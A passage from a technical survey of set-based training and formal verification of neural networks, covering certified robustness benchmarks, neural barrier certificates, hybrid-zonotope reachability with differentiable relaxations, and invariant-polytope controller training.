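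They compared four training methods on four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes. TRADES, a method from 2019, trains on adversarial attacks and computes no enclosures. Each cell lists, in percent, the accuracy on unchanged images, the accuracy under a gradient-based attack and the verified accuracy.

| Images and radius | TRADES | Interval bounds | SABR | Set-based |
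|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4 / 98.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 97.5 / 95.9 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 91.3 / 78.3 / 0 | 72.3 / 61.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 63.3 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 72.4 / 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0 / 67.4 / 0 | 46.5 / 42.1 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 48.0 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 55.2 / 37.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1 / 19.8 / 0 | 9.6 / 8.8 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 12.5 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 14.8 / 0.02 |

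(The paper defines the middle figure as the share of images on which the attack succeeds. That can't be right, because on MNIST this share and the verified share would add up to more than 100%.)

Set-based training gave more accurate networks than interval bounds or SABR on all four datasets. Its verified accuracy was the highest only on MNIST, where its lead over interval bounds was smaller than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, almost no images could be verified. On CIFAR-10, 17% of the images were neither misclassified under attack nor verified, so it's unclear whether the network is robust on them. The figure for interval bounds was 5%.

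The verified figures come from a fast test, a single zonotope pass per image without splitting. It takes about 30 minutes for the 10,000 MNIST test images, while Koller and colleagues cite up to 34 hours for branch-and-bound verification of other MNIST networks. The fast test puts SABR at a disadvantage because its networks usually need the slower branch-and-bound verification. All the CIFAR-10 figures are also lower than the verified accuracy of about 44% that an older interval-trained network by Gowal and colleagues achieved at this radius using interval bounds alone. Koller and colleagues used smaller networks and report the mean of the best three of five runs instead of the best run.

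An epoch (one pass through the training data) on MNIST took 61 seconds with set-based training, 52 with SABR, 20 with interval bounds and 6 with ordinary training.

### How much the size term contributes

Koller and colleagues varied $\tau$ on a smaller network with three layers. On MNIST, verified accuracy was still 89.40% without the size term ($\tau = 0$), so most of the robustness came from the classification loss of the centre. The best setting, $\tau = 0.1$, raised verified accuracy to 94.03% but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 98.87% to 97.57%. The centre's loss can have this effect because the input zonotope is centred on the average of the attacks, and each uncertain ReLU shifts the centre by an amount that depends on the width of the set.

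The size term had a larger effect on CIFAR-10. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.1 increased verified accuracy from 31.98% to 41.57%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 61.42% to 54.90%. Above 0.1, both accuracies fell. At $\tau = 0.1$, the smaller network had a higher verified accuracy than any of the larger networks in the table above, for which Koller and colleagues had set $\tau$ to only 0.005. The weaker verified result of set-based training on CIFAR-10 may be due more to this choice of $\tau$ than to the method.

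Replacing the zonotopes with intervals, while keeping the same loss, lowered verified accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on the small MNIST network and by 1.1 points on the larger one.

### Barrier certificates

A low value of this loss doesn't prove that a network is safe. The classification term never quite reaches zero, and the size term reaches zero only if every input in the set produces the same output. With ART's loss, by contrast, a value of zero was a proof of safety. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, applied the same principle to a harder requirement, which concerns the motion of a system over unlimited time. (In another extension of set-based training, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied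 it to reinforcement learning.)

The system has a state $x$, such as a list of positions and speeds, that changes at the rate $f(x)$. It starts somewhere in an initial set and must never enter a set of unsafe states. Following the system forward in time would require one reachable set after another. A barrier certificate avoids this. It is a function $B$ that assigns a single number to each state and satisfies

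$$B(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe state},$$

$$B(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every initial state},$$

$$\nabla B(x)^\top f(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every state with } B(x) = 0.$$

The expression in the third condition is the Lie derivative, the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. Every trajectory starts with $B \le 0$. To reach an unsafe state, it would have to cross a point where $B = 0$ while $B$ is not falling, which the third condition rules out. The states with $B \le 0$ therefore form a forward-invariant set.

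The neural network in this method is the function $B$, and the goal of training is to find a proof that the system is safe. The network doesn't control anything, and training leaves the system unchanged.

For example, let the state be a single number between 0 and 4 that changes at the rate $f(x) = -x$. It starts between 0 and 1, and the states from 3 to 4 are unsafe. The function $B(x) = x - 2$ is a valid certificate. It lies between 1 and 2 on the unsafe states and between $-2$ and $-1$ on the initial states, and it is zero only at $x = 2$, where its Lie derivative is $-2$.

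### A loss for each condition

Kranzlmüller and colleagues enclose the values of $B$ on the unsafe states and on the initial states. Let $\underline{y}_U$ be the lower end of the first enclosure and $\overline{y}_I$ the upper end of the second. The losses for the first two conditions are

$$L_1 = \max(0,\ \epsilon - \underline{y}_U), \qquad L_2 = \max(0,\ \overline{y}_I),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a small positive margin that makes the inequality strict.

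The third condition is harder to turn into a loss because the zero-level set, where $B = 0$, changes whenever the weights change. Checking the condition on all states would be too strict. In the example, the Lie derivative is $-x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, so the valid certificate would fail. The method therefore recomputes an enclosure of the zero-level set at every training step.

It starts with the whole state space as a zonotope and encloses the values of $B$ on it. Part of this enclosure depends on the same coefficients as the state, and the rest is approximation error. If the errors add up to at most $e$, then $B$ can be zero only where the first part lies between $-e$ and $e$. This gives linear constraints on the coefficients, which exclude states where $B$ can't be zero.

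In the example, the states are $2 + 2z$ and $B$ equals $2z$ with no error, so only $z = 0$ remains, which gives the exact answer $x = 2$. With an error of 0.5, the cut would keep the states from 1.5 to 2.5. The method then splits what is left into smaller zonotopes, discards those on which $B$ can't be zero, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. With each round, the remaining pieces fit the zero-level set more closely.

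For each remaining piece, a backward pass through the network encloses all gradients of $B$ that can occur there, and interval arithmetic encloses the values of $f$. The product of the two contains every Lie derivative on the piece. If $\overline{y}_k$ is its upper end on piece $k$, the third loss is

$$L_3 = \sum_k \max(0,\ \overline{y}_k + \epsilon).$$

Training minimises $L_1 + L_2 + L_3$ and stops when the sum is zero.

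The system is safe if the three losses sum to zero. None of them can be negative, so each must then be zero. If $L_1 = 0$, the lower end of the first enclosure is at least $\epsilon$. This enclosure contains all values of $B$ on the unsafe states, so $B$ is positive on every unsafe state. $L_2 = 0$ gives the second condition in the same way. If $L_3 = 0$, the Lie derivative is at most $-\epsilon$ on every piece. The pieces together cover the zero-level set, so the third condition holds. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. The margin $\epsilon$ leaves some room for rounding errors in the first and third conditions, but the second has no margin.

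### Comparison with alternating training and verification

The usual way to find such a certificate is a counterexample-guided loop like those in the previous section, which starts by training $B$ on sampled states. FOSSIL, a tool from 2021 with a second version in 2024, works this way. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with FOSSIL on 13 systems, using ten random starts for each.

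| System | Dimensions | Hidden layers in $B$ | Set-based, seconds | FOSSIL, seconds | FOSSIL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Two Barriers | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Peruffo | 4 | None | 0.5 | 9.9 | 100% |
| Peruffo | 6 | None | 3.1 | 12.2 | 70% |
| Peruffo | 8 | None | 1.0 | 47.7 | 80% |
| Darboux | 2 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 90% |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 100% |
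| Lyapunov | 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Ratschan (four systems) | 3 to 9 | None | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 100% |

The set-based method found a certificate in all 130 runs and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems. FOSSIL ran on a different computer, which Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe as more powerful. Of the two other tools, SynNBC solved five systems and PRoTECT solved six. Both accept only polynomial dynamics, which excludes five of the 13 systems.

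In eight of the 13 systems, including every one with more than three dimensions, $B$ has no hidden layer or activation function. It is an affine function, so its zero-level set is flat and enclosing its values causes no error. The results therefore support the claim that the method scales well with dimension only for affine certificates. In the other five systems, $B$ has hidden layers of 5 to 10 neurons. FOSSIL was faster on three of these, by a factor of 190 on the Exponential system.

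Kranzlmüller and colleagues don't name the activation function in those five networks. The theorem behind the method requires a differentiable $B$, and a ReLU network isn't differentiable at its kinks, so the results aren't clear evidence about ReLU networks.

### Valid certificates with a positive loss

A loss of zero proves safety, but a positive loss is inconclusive. The system may be unsafe, the network may be too small to represent a certificate, or training may not have found one yet. $B$ may also already satisfy all three conditions, but the enclosures are too loose to confirm it. A solver like FOSSIL's, by contrast, can return a state at which a condition fails.

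Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested how the tightness of the enclosure affects training by varying the number of splits. For the Lyapunov system and a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons, training failed from all ten random starts with one round of eight splits but succeeded from all ten with two rounds. The successful runs prove that the system is safe and that a network of this size can certify it, so the looser enclosure caused the failures. On the Exponential system, the same change raised the success rate of a network with two hidden layers from 0% to 90%.

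Larger networks can lower the success rate. On the four-dimensional Peruffo system, the affine function succeeded in every run, while networks with one hidden layer succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs and those with two in 30% to 50%, depending on the splits. In the main comparison, Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the architecture and the number of splits separately for each system, so the 100% success rate reflects that tuning.

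Finer splitting also slows training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that the time for one training step grows only in proportion to the number of pieces, but that number can grow with the dimension as quickly as the number of boxes does in ART. On the systems with six or more dimensions, they split along only two axes, which was enough for affine certificates.

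## 2025: exact non-convex sets and a differentiable integer program

The exact methods of 2021 and 2022 process the pieces of the reachable set one at a time, and there can be too many of them. Enclosures avoid this problem but can cause false alarms. In 2025, Chung and Kousik kept the exact set and stored all its pieces in a single object, a hybrid zonotope, whose description grows linearly with the number of neurons. Their method takes gradients from a relaxation of an exact collision measure and uses a separate exact check to decide when training can stop. It also accepts input sets and unsafe regions that aren't convex.

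### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope adds binary coefficients $z_b$ to a constrained zonotope. It contains all points

$$c + G_c z_c + G_b z_b \quad \text{with} \quad A_c z_c + A_b z_b = b,$$

where every entry of $z_c$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and every entry of $z_b$ is either $-1$ or $1$. Once the binary coefficients $z_b$ have fixed values, an ordinary constrained zonotope remains. With $n_b$ binary coefficients, the set is therefore a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ constrained zonotopes. For example, $1.5z_b + 0.5z_c$ with no equations describes two separate intervals, $[-2, -1]$ and $[1, 2]$. Affine maps and intersections work as they do for constrained zonotopes.

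The graph of a ReLU is the set of all pairs of an input $v$ and its output $h = \max(v, 0)$. It consists of two line segments, so one binary coefficient is enough to represent it. In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) build the graph from three identical parallelograms. The first meets the second along the flat segment, where the neuron is off, and the third along the sloping segment, where it is on. The binary coefficient selects either the second or the third parallelogram.

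Chung and Kousik use a formula of the same size. For arguments between $-a$ and $a$, it is

$$v = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 - z_1 - z_2 - z_b), \qquad h = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 - z_2),$$

$$z_1 + z_3 + z_b = 1, \qquad z_2 + z_4 - z_b = 1.$$

If $z_b = 1$, the last equation becomes $z_2 + z_4 = 2$. Neither coefficient can exceed 1, so both equal 1. This gives $h = 0$ and $v = -\tfrac{a}{2}(1 + z_1)$, which runs from $-a$ to 0. If $z_b = -1$, the other equation forces $z_1 = z_3 = 1$. Then $v$ and $h$ both equal $\tfrac{a}{2}(1 - z_2)$, which runs from 0 to $a$. The formula has four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and two equations, and it describes no points outside the graph.

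### From one neuron to the whole network

To build the reachable set, a program first combines the input set with one ReLU graph per neuron. The neurons are not yet connected, so any input can occur with any ReLU arguments. The program then connects each layer to the previous one by adding the equations $v_i = W_i x_{i-1} + w_i$, one for each neuron. The last affine layer changes only the centre and the generators.

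Each neuron therefore adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations to those of the input set. A network with 240 neurons adds 960 continuous generators, 240 binary generators and 720 equations. This description is compact, but there are $2^{240}$, or about $10^{72}$, possible binary combinations, and the exponential work arises when a solver has to find which of them contain any points.

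The description of the output set also keeps the input set's coefficients, so each output stays linked to the input that produces it. Ortiz and colleagues point out that the network's part of the description can be reused when the input set changes. Chung and Kousik's collision measure depends on this.

The limit $a$ must be at least as large as any argument that can occur. If an input produces an argument above $a$, no coefficients satisfy the equations, and the input disappears from the set without warning. An unsafe network could then pass the safety check. Ortiz and colleagues note that a large enough $a$ always exists for a bounded input set. But training changes the weights, so $a$ must remain large enough throughout. Chung and Kousik set it to 50 in their benchmark.

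### Measuring a collision by shrinking the input set

The collision set $Q$ is again a hybrid zonotope. A mixed-integer linear program can decide whether $Q$ is empty by searching for valid coefficients. But as in the 2021 method, training needs a number rather than a yes-or-no answer.

The 2021 method limited all coefficients by the same $v$ and minimised $v$. That can't work for the ReLU graph above, because each neuron has two coefficients that must equal 1, so $v$ could never be below 1 and the loss could never be positive. Chung and Kousik therefore apply a shared limit, $r$, to only some of the coefficients. In their scaled hybrid zonotope, the first $n_r$ continuous coefficients lie between $-r$ and $r$, and the others keep their usual limits. Users can reorder the columns to scale any of the input set's continuous coefficients.

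If the scaled coefficients all belong to the input set, changing $r$ in the description of the output gives exactly the image of the scaled input set. The ReLU graphs stay intact. The collision measure is then the optimum of

$$\begin{aligned} r^* = \min\ r \quad \text{subject to} \quad & A_c z_c + A_b z_b = b, \\ & |z_{c,j}| \le r \ \text{ for } j \le n_r, \\ & |z_{c,j}| \le 1 \ \text{ for } j > n_r, \\ & z_b \in \{-1, 1\}^{n_b}, \end{aligned}$$

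where the matrices and $b$ describe $Q$. The collision set is empty exactly when $r^* > 1$. If $Q$ contains a point, the coefficients of that point satisfy all the constraints with $r = 1$, so $r^*$ is at most 1. Conversely, if $r^*$ is at most 1, the optimal coefficients are all within their normal limits and describe a point of $Q$. It can also happen that no value of $r$ works, for example because the arguments would have to exceed $a$. The network is safe in that case too.

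The collision loss is again $\ell = 1 - r^*$, but $r^*$ is now the factor by which the input set must be scaled so that its image just touches the unsafe region. Take the two networks from the 2021 example, $y = x + 1$ and $y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and unsafe outputs from 1.5 to 2.5. The first network's outputs become unsafe at $x = 0.5$ and the second's at $x = 0.75$, so the losses are 0.5 and 0.25. These losses differ because the second network is safe on a larger part of the input set. The 2021 losses differed only because of how the reachable set, which is $[0, 2]$ for both networks, was written.

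For a set with several pieces, the effect of scaling depends on which coefficients the user scales. If the input set is $1.5z_b + 0.5z_c$, scaling $z_c$ shrinks each of the two intervals towards its centre, at $-1.5$ or $1.5$, rather than towards the origin.

### Why the gradient comes from a relaxation

Chung and Kousik don't differentiate $r^*$ itself. They argue that the optimum of a mixed-integer program can stay the same when its data change slightly, so its gradient can be zero or undefined. This happens, for example, when the centre of the input set already produces an unsafe output. The set still contains its centre however far it shrinks, so $r^* = 0$, and a small change in the weights usually leaves it at 0.

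The objection doesn't apply to every collision, however. For the network $y = k\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and unsafe outputs from 0.8 to 1.2, the outputs become unsafe at $x = 0.8/k$, so $r^* = 0.8/k$, which is differentiable in $k$. More generally, fixing the binary coefficients at their optimal values after solving the MILP leaves a linear program, whose multipliers give the derivative of $r^*$ wherever that derivative exists. This gradient would reflect only the piece of the reachable set that determines $r^*$, and it would jump when a different piece determines $r^*$. Computing it would also require solving the MILP to optimality at every step. Chung and Kousik did not test this option.

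They relax the problem instead. The binary coefficients may now take any value between $-1$ and $1$, which turns the MILP into an LP. For a single neuron, this replaces the graph of the ReLU by the triangle

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le \tfrac{1}{2}(v + a),$$

the same shape that Wong and Kolter used, but stretched over the full range from $-a$ to $a$.

The second change is a logarithmic barrier. The program minimises

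$$r - \mu \sum_i \ln s_i,$$

where the $s_i$ are the non-negative variables of the LP, including the gaps between the coefficients and their limits. The logarithm falls without bound as a gap closes, so the barrier keeps the solution away from every limit. It also makes the objective strictly convex. The problem then has a single solution, which moves smoothly with the data, so a program can differentiate the optimality conditions without the singular matrices that could occur in the 2021 method. If $\tilde r^*$ is the scaling factor at this solution, training follows the gradient of the surrogate loss $\tilde\ell = 1 - \tilde r^*$.

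### What the surrogate loss proves

Every solution of the MILP is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so relaxing cannot raise the minimum. In the limit as $\mu$ approaches zero, $\tilde r^* \le r^*$ and therefore $\tilde\ell \ge \ell$, so a negative surrogate loss proves that the network is safe.

With a positive $\mu$, the inequality can fail. Suppose the only constraint is $r \ge 0.95$. The barrier objective $r - \mu \ln(r - 0.95)$ is smallest at $r = 0.95 + \mu$, so $\mu = 0.1$ gives 1.05. The surrogate loss is then $-0.05$, although the true loss is 0.05 and the network is unsafe. A standard bound for barrier methods limits the error to $\mu$ times the number of logarithms. There are more than 100 logarithms even for a network with 10 neurons, so with the benchmark's $\mu = 0.1$ the bound guarantees only that the error is below about 11, which is useless when the safety threshold is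 1.

The surrogate can also stay positive long after the network has become safe, because the relaxation is loose. In the example $y = k\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, without the barrier and with $a = 1$, the smallest valid value, the upper side of the triangle gives $\tilde r^* = 1.6/k - 1$ while the network is unsafe and $k$ is at most 1.6. For $k = 1$, the surrogate loss is 0.4, twice the true loss, but both reach zero at $k = 0.8$.

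With $a = 2$, the relaxed neuron can output up to 1 even at $x = 0$. This is unsafe for $k = 1$, so $\tilde r^* = 0$ and the surrogate loss is 1, with zero gradient. The loss starts to fall only when $k$ drops below 0.8, where the network is already safe, and becomes negative only when $k$ is below 0.533.

With $a = 50$, as in the benchmark, a relaxed neuron with an argument of zero can output anything from 0 to 25. The relaxed network can then probably reach the unsafe region from the centre of the input set alone, so the LP without a barrier would have no useful gradient. If so, the benchmark's training signal came entirely from the barrier. This would fit Chung and Kousik's advice not to make $\mu$ too small, and their observation that networks become safe long before $\tilde\ell$ turns negative.

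For these reasons, training ends based on an exact check rather than the surrogate. Every few iterations, a solver runs the exact feasibility MILP on the collision set, and training stops once the set is empty. Only this check proves safety, so errors in the surrogate can slow training but can't make an unsafe network pass. Any other complete verifier could replace the MILP check.

### The benchmark

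Chung and Kousik reused the input set, unsafe square and target function of the 2021 experiment. They first trained networks of different sizes to approximate the function. The target function's outputs first both reach 1 at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.637$, so its $r^*$ is 0.637 and its collision loss is 0.363.

They then trained on the surrogate loss alone, scaling both input coefficients ($n_r = 2$), and ran the exact check every five iterations. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.02, and ran the 2021 method with the same optimiser and learning rate for comparison.

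| Method | Hidden layers | Iterations | Seconds per update | Seconds per exact check | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 25 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.081 |
| 2025 | 20 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.111 |
| 2025 | 30 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.107 |
| 2025 | 60 | 20 | 0.140 | 0.026 | 2.767 |
| 2025 | 120 | 10 | 1.205 | 0.101 | 11.046 |
| 2025 | 240 | 5 | 11.885 | 0.317 | 47.855 |
| 2025 | 120, 120 | 5 | 11.755 | 0.423 | 47.444 |
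| 2025 | 80, 80, 80 | 5 | 11.832 | 1.396 | 48.722 |
| 2021 | 10 | 10 | 0.373 | none | 3.727 |
| 2021 | 20 | 5 | 319.589 | none | 1,597.947 |
| 2021 | 30 | timed out | timed out | none | timed out |

The new method made every network safe. It was 46 times as fast as the old method for networks with 10 neurons and about 14,000 times as fast for those with 20.

The second ratio exaggerates the advantage of hybrid zonotopes, because the old method went through all $2^{20}$ on/off patterns. If it split one neuron at a time instead, it would need at most 2,700 LPs per iteration. If each LP took about 0.3 milliseconds, as each pattern did, an iteration would take under a second instead of more than five minutes. That would still be roughly 75 times as long as an update with the new method.

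### Where the time goes

The exact check took 0.3 seconds for a single layer of 240 neurons and 1.4 seconds for three layers of 80, even though its worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Chung and Kousik suggest that optimisations inside the commercial solver Gurobi explain this speed. The problem may also be easier than the worst case because there are only two inputs, so one layer of 240 neurons divides the input space into at most 28,921 regions, far fewer than the $2^{240}$ conceivable activation patterns. The check could take much longer for networks with more inputs.

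Differentiating the relaxed problem took 38.5% of the training time with 10 neurons and 97.9% with 240, because this step inverts matrices whose size grows with the number of neurons. Inversion time grows with the cube of matrix size. Going from 120 to 240 neurons made each update take almost ten times as long, slightly more than the factor of eight expected from cubic growth. Even at the cubic rate, one update with 1,000 neurons would take about 14 minutes. The three networks with 240 neurons had nearly equal update times, so update time depends on the total number of neurons and hardly on how they are arranged in layers.

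Chung and Kousik tried replacing the inversions with a least-squares method, but it was no faster. They propose a different formulation of the optimality conditions for future work. A simpler remedy may be to solve one linear system instead of computing a full inverse, which is enough to get the gradient because the loss is a single number. The LP solver already solves a system of similar size at each step, and all its steps together took at most 2.1% of the time with 240 neurons. The bottleneck may therefore be the implementation rather than the method.

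Checking more often would also save time on large networks, as Chung and Kousik point out. The five iterations listed for 240 neurons were four updates followed by the first check, since the timings add up only that way. The network may have been safe after the first update, which took 12 seconds. Checking after every update would have added less than a second in total and could have saved up to 36 seconds.

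### Fast, but at what accuracy?

The benchmark measures only how quickly training moves the reachable set out of the unsafe region. Chung and Kousik left the task loss out of both methods and didn't report how well the networks approximated the target function after training. A network that no longer approximated the function at all would still count as a success. The 2021 experiment was much smaller, but it included a task loss and reported its final value.

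The low number of updates doesn't answer the question either. In its first steps, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. A wide network has more weights, and their small changes can add up to a large change in the output. This may be why the network with 240 neurons needed at most four updates while the one with 10 neurons needed more than 20. The larger network may also have moved much further from the target function than safety required.

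Chung and Kousik used two convex sets in the benchmark so that they could include the 2021 method, which was so slow that they ran each configuration only once. The timings therefore don't show how often training fails from other starting weights. The paper uses non-convex sets only in its two control demonstrations.

### Could a tighter relaxation help?

The convex hull of a non-convex set is the smallest convex set that contains it, so no convex relaxation can be smaller. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) calls a hybrid zonotope sharp if its convex relaxation equals its convex hull. Sharpness depends on how the set is described, so the same set can have both sharp and non-sharp descriptions.

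The ReLU graph above is sharp because the triangle is its convex hull. Glunt and colleagues prove that affine maps and the combination of independent sets preserve sharpness. But intersections often destroy sharpness, and the equations that connect the layers are imposed through intersections.

For example, the network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $y = x$, so its graph is a straight line, which is its own convex hull. But with $a = 1$, each relaxed neuron can output anything from 0 to 0.5 when $x = 0$, so the relaxed network can output anything from $-0.5$ to 0.5.

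Glunt and colleagues found a much larger loss of precision in a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. They computed the set of inputs whose output is at least 0.5. Its relaxation covered the entire input domain, including the centre. In Chung and Kousik's method, such a relaxation would give $\tilde r^* = 0$ without the barrier.

A sharp description should therefore improve the surrogate, although neither paper tests this. Without the barrier, $\tilde r^*$ would be the factor at which the shrunken input set just touches the convex hull of the unsafe inputs. For the benchmark's target function, the unsafe inputs all lie near one corner of the input square. Calculating the factor from their convex hull also gives 0.637, so the relaxed measure would equal the exact one.

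A sharp description would not help in every case. If the unsafe inputs lie on opposite sides of the centre, as they do when a network computes $|x|$ and large outputs are unsafe, their convex hull contains the centre. The surrogate would then still be stuck at its maximum.

The larger obstacle is the size of sharp descriptions. Glunt and colleagues produce them with the reformulation-linearisation technique, which multiplies the constraints by products of the binary coefficients and replaces each product with a new variable. Their example had 21 continuous coefficients, 5 binary ones and 14 equations after they removed redundant parts. The sharp version had 2,042 continuous coefficients and 1,792 equations. By the same formulas, the benchmark's smallest collision set, with 10 neurons, would grow to about 136,000 continuous coefficients and 123,000 equations if nothing were removed first.

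Some growth of this kind is unavoidable unless P = NP. The convex hull of an empty set is empty, so with a sharp description, an LP alone could decide whether a network is safe. An algorithm that always produced such a description in polynomial time would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The technique also has levels that require less computation, using only products of a few binary coefficients. In Glunt and colleagues' example, the first level needed 504 equations, and its relaxation had an area only 3.2% larger than the convex hull. For the benchmark's network with 240 neurons, though, their formula gives about 1.1 million equations even at this level, compared with 722 in the original collision set, which is far too many for a method that already takes 12 seconds per update.

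Tighter bounds on the individual neurons look more practical. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) replaces the common range from $-a$ to $a$ with a separate interval for each neuron's argument, computed with CROWN, a fast method that runs on graphics processors. Neurons that are always on or always off then need no binary coefficient, and the triangles of the others shrink to fit their intervals. During training, the program would have to recompute the intervals as the weights change, but the relaxation and the matrices would be smaller.

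### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Chung and Kousik's method applies only to fully connected ReLU networks. Researchers have extended hybrid zonotopes to other architectures, but for verification, not training.

The same paper by Zhang and Xu covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. A convolution is multiplication of the image by a large matrix of mostly zeros. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with its mean, is also a matrix product. Max pooling takes the largest value of each patch and is piecewise affine, so a hybrid zonotope can represent it exactly. A convolutional network can thus be rewritten as a fully connected one, but with very many neurons.

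Zhang and Xu reduce that number by removing neurons that have little influence on the next layer. They measure influence by multiplying the width of a neuron's output range by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. They replace each removed neuron with an interval that covers everything it could have contributed to the next layer. The result is an enclosure, which is exact if the program removes no neurons and relaxes no ReLUs.

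They tested the method on two MNIST networks with 1,000 images each, and compared it with $\alpha$-CROWN, a verifier that encloses the outputs in intervals. In the hardest test, every bright pixel could take any value from zero to 5% of full brightness. The hybrid zonotopes verified 69.2% of the images for the smaller network and 68.8% for the larger one, while $\alpha$-CROWN verified 67.9% and 66.7%. The hybrid zonotopes took three to five times as long. For smaller changes, the two methods verified almost the same share of images.

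On a CIFAR-10 network, the method reduced 62,464 neurons to 3,295 when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. Zhang and Xu report that reducing the network and computing the reachable set took 3.19 seconds on average, but they don't report how many images they could verify. Training at this size with Chung and Kousik's implementation would be impractical. If all the remaining neurons needed a binary coefficient, a single update would take more than eight hours because computation time grows cubically.

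Recurrent networks keep a hidden state from one time step to the next, so each layer depends on the layer below and on its own earlier values. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, represent the pairs of first and later states exactly with hybrid zonotopes. A program can use these sets to compute which states the system can reach from a set of initial states, or which initial states lead to an unsafe set.

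Each neuron that can switch adds a binary coefficient at every time step, so Zhang and Xu let the user set a maximum number of these coefficients. If a neuron's argument ranges from $\alpha < 0$ to $\beta > 0$, the triangle around its graph has area $-\alpha\beta/2$. The program ranks such neurons by this area, keeps the exact graph for those with the largest triangles, and relaxes the others. Raising the maximum can only make the reachable set tighter, and the set becomes exact once every such neuron has its own binary coefficient.

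In Chung and Kousik's training, such a limit could shorten only the exact check, and a partly relaxed check would reject some safe networks. The limit would not affect the gradients, because the surrogate loss already relaxes every binary coefficient.

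## 2024 to 2026: controllers trained to stay safe in a feedback loop

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and outputs a control input, such as a motor force. This input changes the state, the controller reads the new state, and the loop repeats. An output that looks harmless can therefore lead to a crash a hundred steps later.

Forward invariance makes it possible to check all the steps at once. Let $F(x, u)$ be the state that follows the state $x$ under the control input $u$, let $\xi$ be the controller, and let $S$ be a set of safe states. If

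$$\{F(x, \xi(x)) : x \in S\} \subseteq S,$$

then a system that starts in $S$ is still there after one step, and therefore after two, and never leaves. The left-hand side is a reachable set. Its input set is $S$, and its unsafe region is everything outside $S$. Barrier certificates prove the same property for a fixed system, whereas here the network controls the system, so training changes how the system moves.

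### Invariant polytopes

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train controllers for systems whose state changes continuously, so there is no next step to check. The state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x, \xi(x), w)$, where $\xi$ is the controller and $w$ is a disturbance that may take any value in a known range. A trajectory can leave a set only through its boundary, so the set is forward invariant if the motion on the boundary never points outwards.

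For a box with $n$ coordinates, this gives $2n$ conditions: each $x_i$ must not increase on the face where it is largest or decrease on the face where it is smallest. The method bounds the rate of change of $x_i$ on each of these faces and keeps only the worst value, so there is one number per face. Harapanahalli and Coogan treat these numbers as the speeds of the faces of a moving box, and call the result the embedding system. If the numbers satisfy all $2n$ conditions, the box is invariant under all permitted disturbances.

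The enclosure has to account for how the controller's output depends on the state. Suppose $x_1$ changes at the rate $x_2 + u$, both states lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the controller computes $u = -x_1 - x_2$. On the face $x_1 = 1$, the terms in $x_2$ cancel and the rate is exactly $-1$. Bounding $x_2$ and $u$ separately gives the intervals $[-1, 1]$ and $[-2, 0]$, so the bound on their sum is as high as 1, which wrongly suggests that $x_1$ could rise above 1. Harapanahalli and Coogan use CROWN to bound the network between two affine functions of the state, which lets such terms cancel.

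For many machines, no controller can make a box invariant. The standard example is the double integrator, a cart with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ whose motor sets the acceleration $u$. At the corner where $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the cart is at the edge of the box and moving outwards. The motor can change the velocity only gradually, so the cart leaves the box whatever the controller does.

Harapanahalli and Coogan cut off that corner by also requiring $x_1 + x_2$ to lie between $-1$ and $1$, which turns the box into a hexagon. When the position is 1, the velocity can now be at most 0, so the cart no longer moves outwards. With the controller $u = -2x_1 - 3x_2$, the hexagon is invariant.

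To check a polytope with the same face-by-face method, they describe the state by three numbers, $y = (x_1,\ x_2,\ x_1 + x_2)$. The hexagon is then the part of a three-dimensional box that lies on the plane $y_3 = y_1 + y_2$. The method uses this equation to narrow the intervals on each face before it bounds the rates.

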